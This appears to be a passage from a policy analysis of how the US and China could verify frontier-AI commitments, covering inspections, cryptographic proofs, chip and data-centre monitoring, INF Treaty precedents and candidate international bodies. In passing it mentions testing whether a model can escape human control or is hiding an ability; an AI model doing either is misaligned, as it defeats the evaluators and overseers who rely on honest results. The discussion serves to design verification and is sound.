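Researchers have gone further than the governments. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, twelve Chinese and Western researchers examine how the two countries could check each other's commitments. They draw on past cooperation and discuss how to turn broad goals into checkable claims. For example, a promise to "develop AI responsibly" is too vague to verify, but it could be made specific enough by promising to run a named test on every model above a certain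 size before release.

They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. In general, oversight relies on people, proofs rely on mathematics, and infrastructure checks rely on chips and data centres. The table shows what typical versions of each would require:

| Approach | What the inspected side reveals | Whom or what the other side must trust |
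|---|---|---|
| **Oversight**, such as inspections and interviews | Documents, staff and premises | The inspectors, and the completeness of what the company shows them |
| **Proof**, such as a cryptographic record of a test | A fingerprint of the model and a proof of the result | The cryptography, the software and the choice of what to prove |
| **Infrastructure**, such as monitoring of data centres | Where the chips are and how the company has used them | The chip makers and whoever guards the monitoring equipment |

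Inspectors can follow up something odd, such as an engineer's account that contradicts the written record. They may also see more than they need to. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq gathered intelligence that reached the US government.

A developer can publish a fingerprint of its model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. It can then use a cryptographic proof to show that a model with this fingerprint passed a particular test, without disclosing the weights. But the proof doesn't cover a second model that the developer never mentioned, and generating a proof for a large model has usually taken far more computing power than running the test.

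Infrastructure checks could help find that second model. An article in War on the Rocks notes that data centres and their power supplies are physically visible. Once inspectors have identified the data centres, an agreement could require the owners to hand over records of chip use. Special hardware could also confirm what kind of work a chip had done without revealing the details.

Each government may distrust the other country's chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, over possible "backdoors" in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any. According to Bessent, Chinese companies have since ordered few of the more advanced H200 chips while China builds its own. The United States might therefore have to rely on records from Chinese chips, and China on records from American ones.

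Each side could reduce this problem by taking apart randomly chosen chips. Suppose somebody has altered 50 chips in a batch of 1,000, and experts would recognise an altered chip. Examining 60 chips would give them about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was altered. If only one chip had been altered, their chance would be 6%. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting widespread tampering than at detecting a single altered chip.

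Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. They also want government bodies and companies to help work out arrangements that both countries could accept.

### How paired inspections worked for missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows that rivals can inspect each other on equal terms. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987, banning ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

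Each side first gave the other a list of its missiles and the sites where it kept them. Inspectors checked the lists, watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that sites had closed. Each side could also visit listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. The inspectors named the site only after they had arrived in the country, and their hosts then had nine hours to get them there.

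Each country also let up to 30 foreign inspectors live beside a missile plant. The Americans watched the gates of a factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviets watched a plant at Magna, Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked like that of the banned SS-20. The Americans could therefore measure and X-ray large loads as they left, but they had no right to walk around the factory. In March 1990 Soviet officials sent some missiles out without letting the Americans X-ray them, because the two sides disagreed about how the machine should work, but they later settled the dispute.

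Reciprocity also changed what the United States asked for. American negotiators wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites anywhere in the Soviet Union. Once the Soviet side accepted this in principle, US officials began to worry about what Soviet inspectors would see at American bases and companies. The two governments agreed to limit inspections to listed sites instead. Reciprocity can restrain inspectors, but it can also lead both sides to settle for weaker inspections.

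The treaty did not create lasting trust between the two governments. Its inspections ended in 2001, as planned. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year to check for secret underground nuclear tests. The United States wanted at least seven, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which, according to War on the Rocks, were the ones that needed intrusive verification. AI negotiators could likewise limit an agreement to promises that are easy to check.

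### Inspectors inside AI laboratories

A 2026 proposal would go further than the INF Treaty and let inspectors work throughout AI laboratories. INF inspectors at Votkinsk could learn most of what they needed from the size and shape of a load, but inspectors at the gate of an AI company would learn very little, because a hard drive looks the same whether the model on it is dangerous or harmless. To check how a company trained and tested its models, inspectors would probably need to see its computing records, read its test results and talk to its staff.

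Inspectors' access would make theft easier. In September 2026 three American government agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their outputs. China called the accusation groundless. American officials who believe the accusation would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into OpenAI or Anthropic. Chinese officials have a similar reason for caution, since Bessent says American companies must stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models.

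Even under identical rules, inspection could also cause a greater loss to the country that is ahead, so good protection for secrets matters most to that country. Suppose, for illustration, that an American laboratory's secrets are worth 100 units to its Chinese rival, and the rival's secrets are worth 60 to the United States. If inspectors leaked a tenth of each, the United States would lose 10 units and gain 6. It would accept inspection only if what it learned about the safety of Chinese models was worth more than the 4-unit difference. If better safeguards reduced the leak to a hundredth, the difference would be only 0.4 units.

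China would have its own secrets to protect. Its leading companies already publish the weights of many models, but inspectors might learn how many advanced chips China has and how it got them. The US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on those chips, and on renting them abroad, three days before the Shenzhen summit. A Chinese official could reasonably fear that American inspectors would use their visits to enforce those restrictions.

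Hidden sites are harder to deal with. Suppose a country lists 50 data centres and breaks the rules at one of them. Inspectors who visited 20 randomly chosen sites a year would have a 40% chance of reaching it in one year and 78% over three years. If the country left that data centre off the list, the chance would be zero. Satellite images, electricity use and records of chip sales could help find large unlisted sites. Whistleblowers could report smaller ones, though an employee in either country would need to be brave to tell a foreign inspector.

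Hidden sites would matter less if the agreement covered only the largest training runs, which need many chips and a lot of power. But smaller runs may become dangerous as training methods improve, so the two countries would have to keep lowering the size limit. A hidden site that was too small to matter when they signed might be large enough a few years later.

### Tests with code that both sides have inspected

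One answer to the fear of theft is to have a computer process the secrets so that no foreign inspector sees them, as Singapore's institute did when it tested a Google model in a secure enclave. Both sides would have to approve the code before it ran, as in that test. Rival governments could also pick the computer at random from several identical ones, so that neither side can prepare it in advance, and limit its output to a pass or a fail instead of summary scores.

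The United States and Russia tried something similar for nuclear warheads. From 1996 to 2002 they worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency on equipment that would measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show only a green or red light. The warhead's owner wanted to be sure the equipment would not reveal the design, while the inspectors wanted to be sure nobody had rigged the light. Engineers built working prototypes, but the governments never used them for routine inspections.

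A pass or fail result reveals at most one bit of information, so even 10,000 results would reveal no more than 1,250 bytes, while the weights of a leading model can fill hundreds of gigabytes. But a few bits can still be valuable to a rival. If it learns that a model can design a new pathogen, it knows that such a model is possible and might try to build one.

The test also applies only to the model inside the computer, so a developer could submit a safe version and use another one unless the agreement also let inspectors compare the submitted model's fingerprint with that of the model in use. Both sides would still need to trust the hardware. The method is therefore best suited to checking a specific claim about a model both sides have already identified, and it could replace only part of a laboratory inspection.

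### Which work could rivals share?

The two countries could start with research that reveals little about their best models. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues assessed whether different kinds of joint work might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival a chance to do harm (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). They found that research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols was more suitable for cooperation than joint evaluations.

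Engineers can design a tamper-resistant container for chips, or agree on how to write up a test, without showing each other an advanced model, but joint evaluation may require access to a model and to the techniques that bring out its most dangerous abilities. An expert who knows how to make a model describe a pathogen for a test also knows how an attacker could do it.

This makes one of the official topics awkward. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, considers methods of testing for dangerous new capabilities, such as the ability to discover new pathogens or escape human control, among the most valuable things the two countries could share. But it recommends only limited sharing, through the government dialogue and, for less sensitive subjects, unofficial meetings of experts.

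The two recommendations are compatible if the governments share general methods and keep the most dangerous details to themselves. For instance, they could agree on how many times to repeat a test, or how to check that a model isn't hiding an ability, without exchanging the pathogen questions. But a sceptical government might not believe a result if it could not see the questions, as with CAISI's secret tests of Chinese models.

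Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked on both this paper and the Safe AI Forum's, so the two papers' interest in verification research is not fully independent. Neither paper shows that officials in Washington or Beijing would accept the results of such research.

### Which international body might both accept?

China says it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, alongside its talks with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Its foreign ministry also objects to "closed and exclusive" groups. A spokesperson repeated that objection when asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, as China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026) reported. China could raise the same objection to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation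 and Science, which it does not belong to.

The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from the same country. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegation argued that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role. The panel nonetheless has two American members, as well as two Chinese members.

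The panel could give advice that neither government controls, but it can't settle a dispute about a particular model. Its job is to summarise existing research on civilian AI, and it has no power to test models or enter companies. It could still explain which tests are reliable. Its broad membership might reassure a third government, as the Arab League's divided membership may have reassured Tunisians.

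China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan there in July 2025, presenting it as a way to coordinate AI rules and share the benefits of AI with poorer countries. An organisation with many developing countries as members could appeal to governments that feel left out of American and British testing. But if China supplied most of its money and staff, Washington could object for the same reasons that Beijing might object to a body with American funding. Its independence would depend on who appointed the evaluators and whether they could publish a critical report about a Chinese model.

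American opposition is a problem for any global body. Trump said at the Shenzhen meeting the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States might more readily accept a voluntary arrangement between testing institutes than an organisation with its own powers.

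A report from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, proposes that countries start by exchanging methods and work towards mutual recognition, where each accepts the other's test results without repeating the tests. Mutual recognition requires much more trust than exchanging methods, because a government has to rely on foreign testers even when their results are inconvenient.

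Experience with medicines suggests that this could take a long time. The United States and the European Union agreed in 1998 to work towards relying on each other's inspections of drug factories. They were allies with established inspectors and broadly similar standards, but American regulators still had to assess each EU country's inspectorate, and they did not finish for human medicines until 2019.

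American and Chinese testers could begin by running the same public tests on two models that anyone can download, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and a DeepSeek model, and comparing their logs. Their scores would probably differ at first because their software differed, as happened with three friendly institutes in 2024. If the testers could explain the gap, each government would have some evidence of the other's competence before either had to accept a result it disliked.
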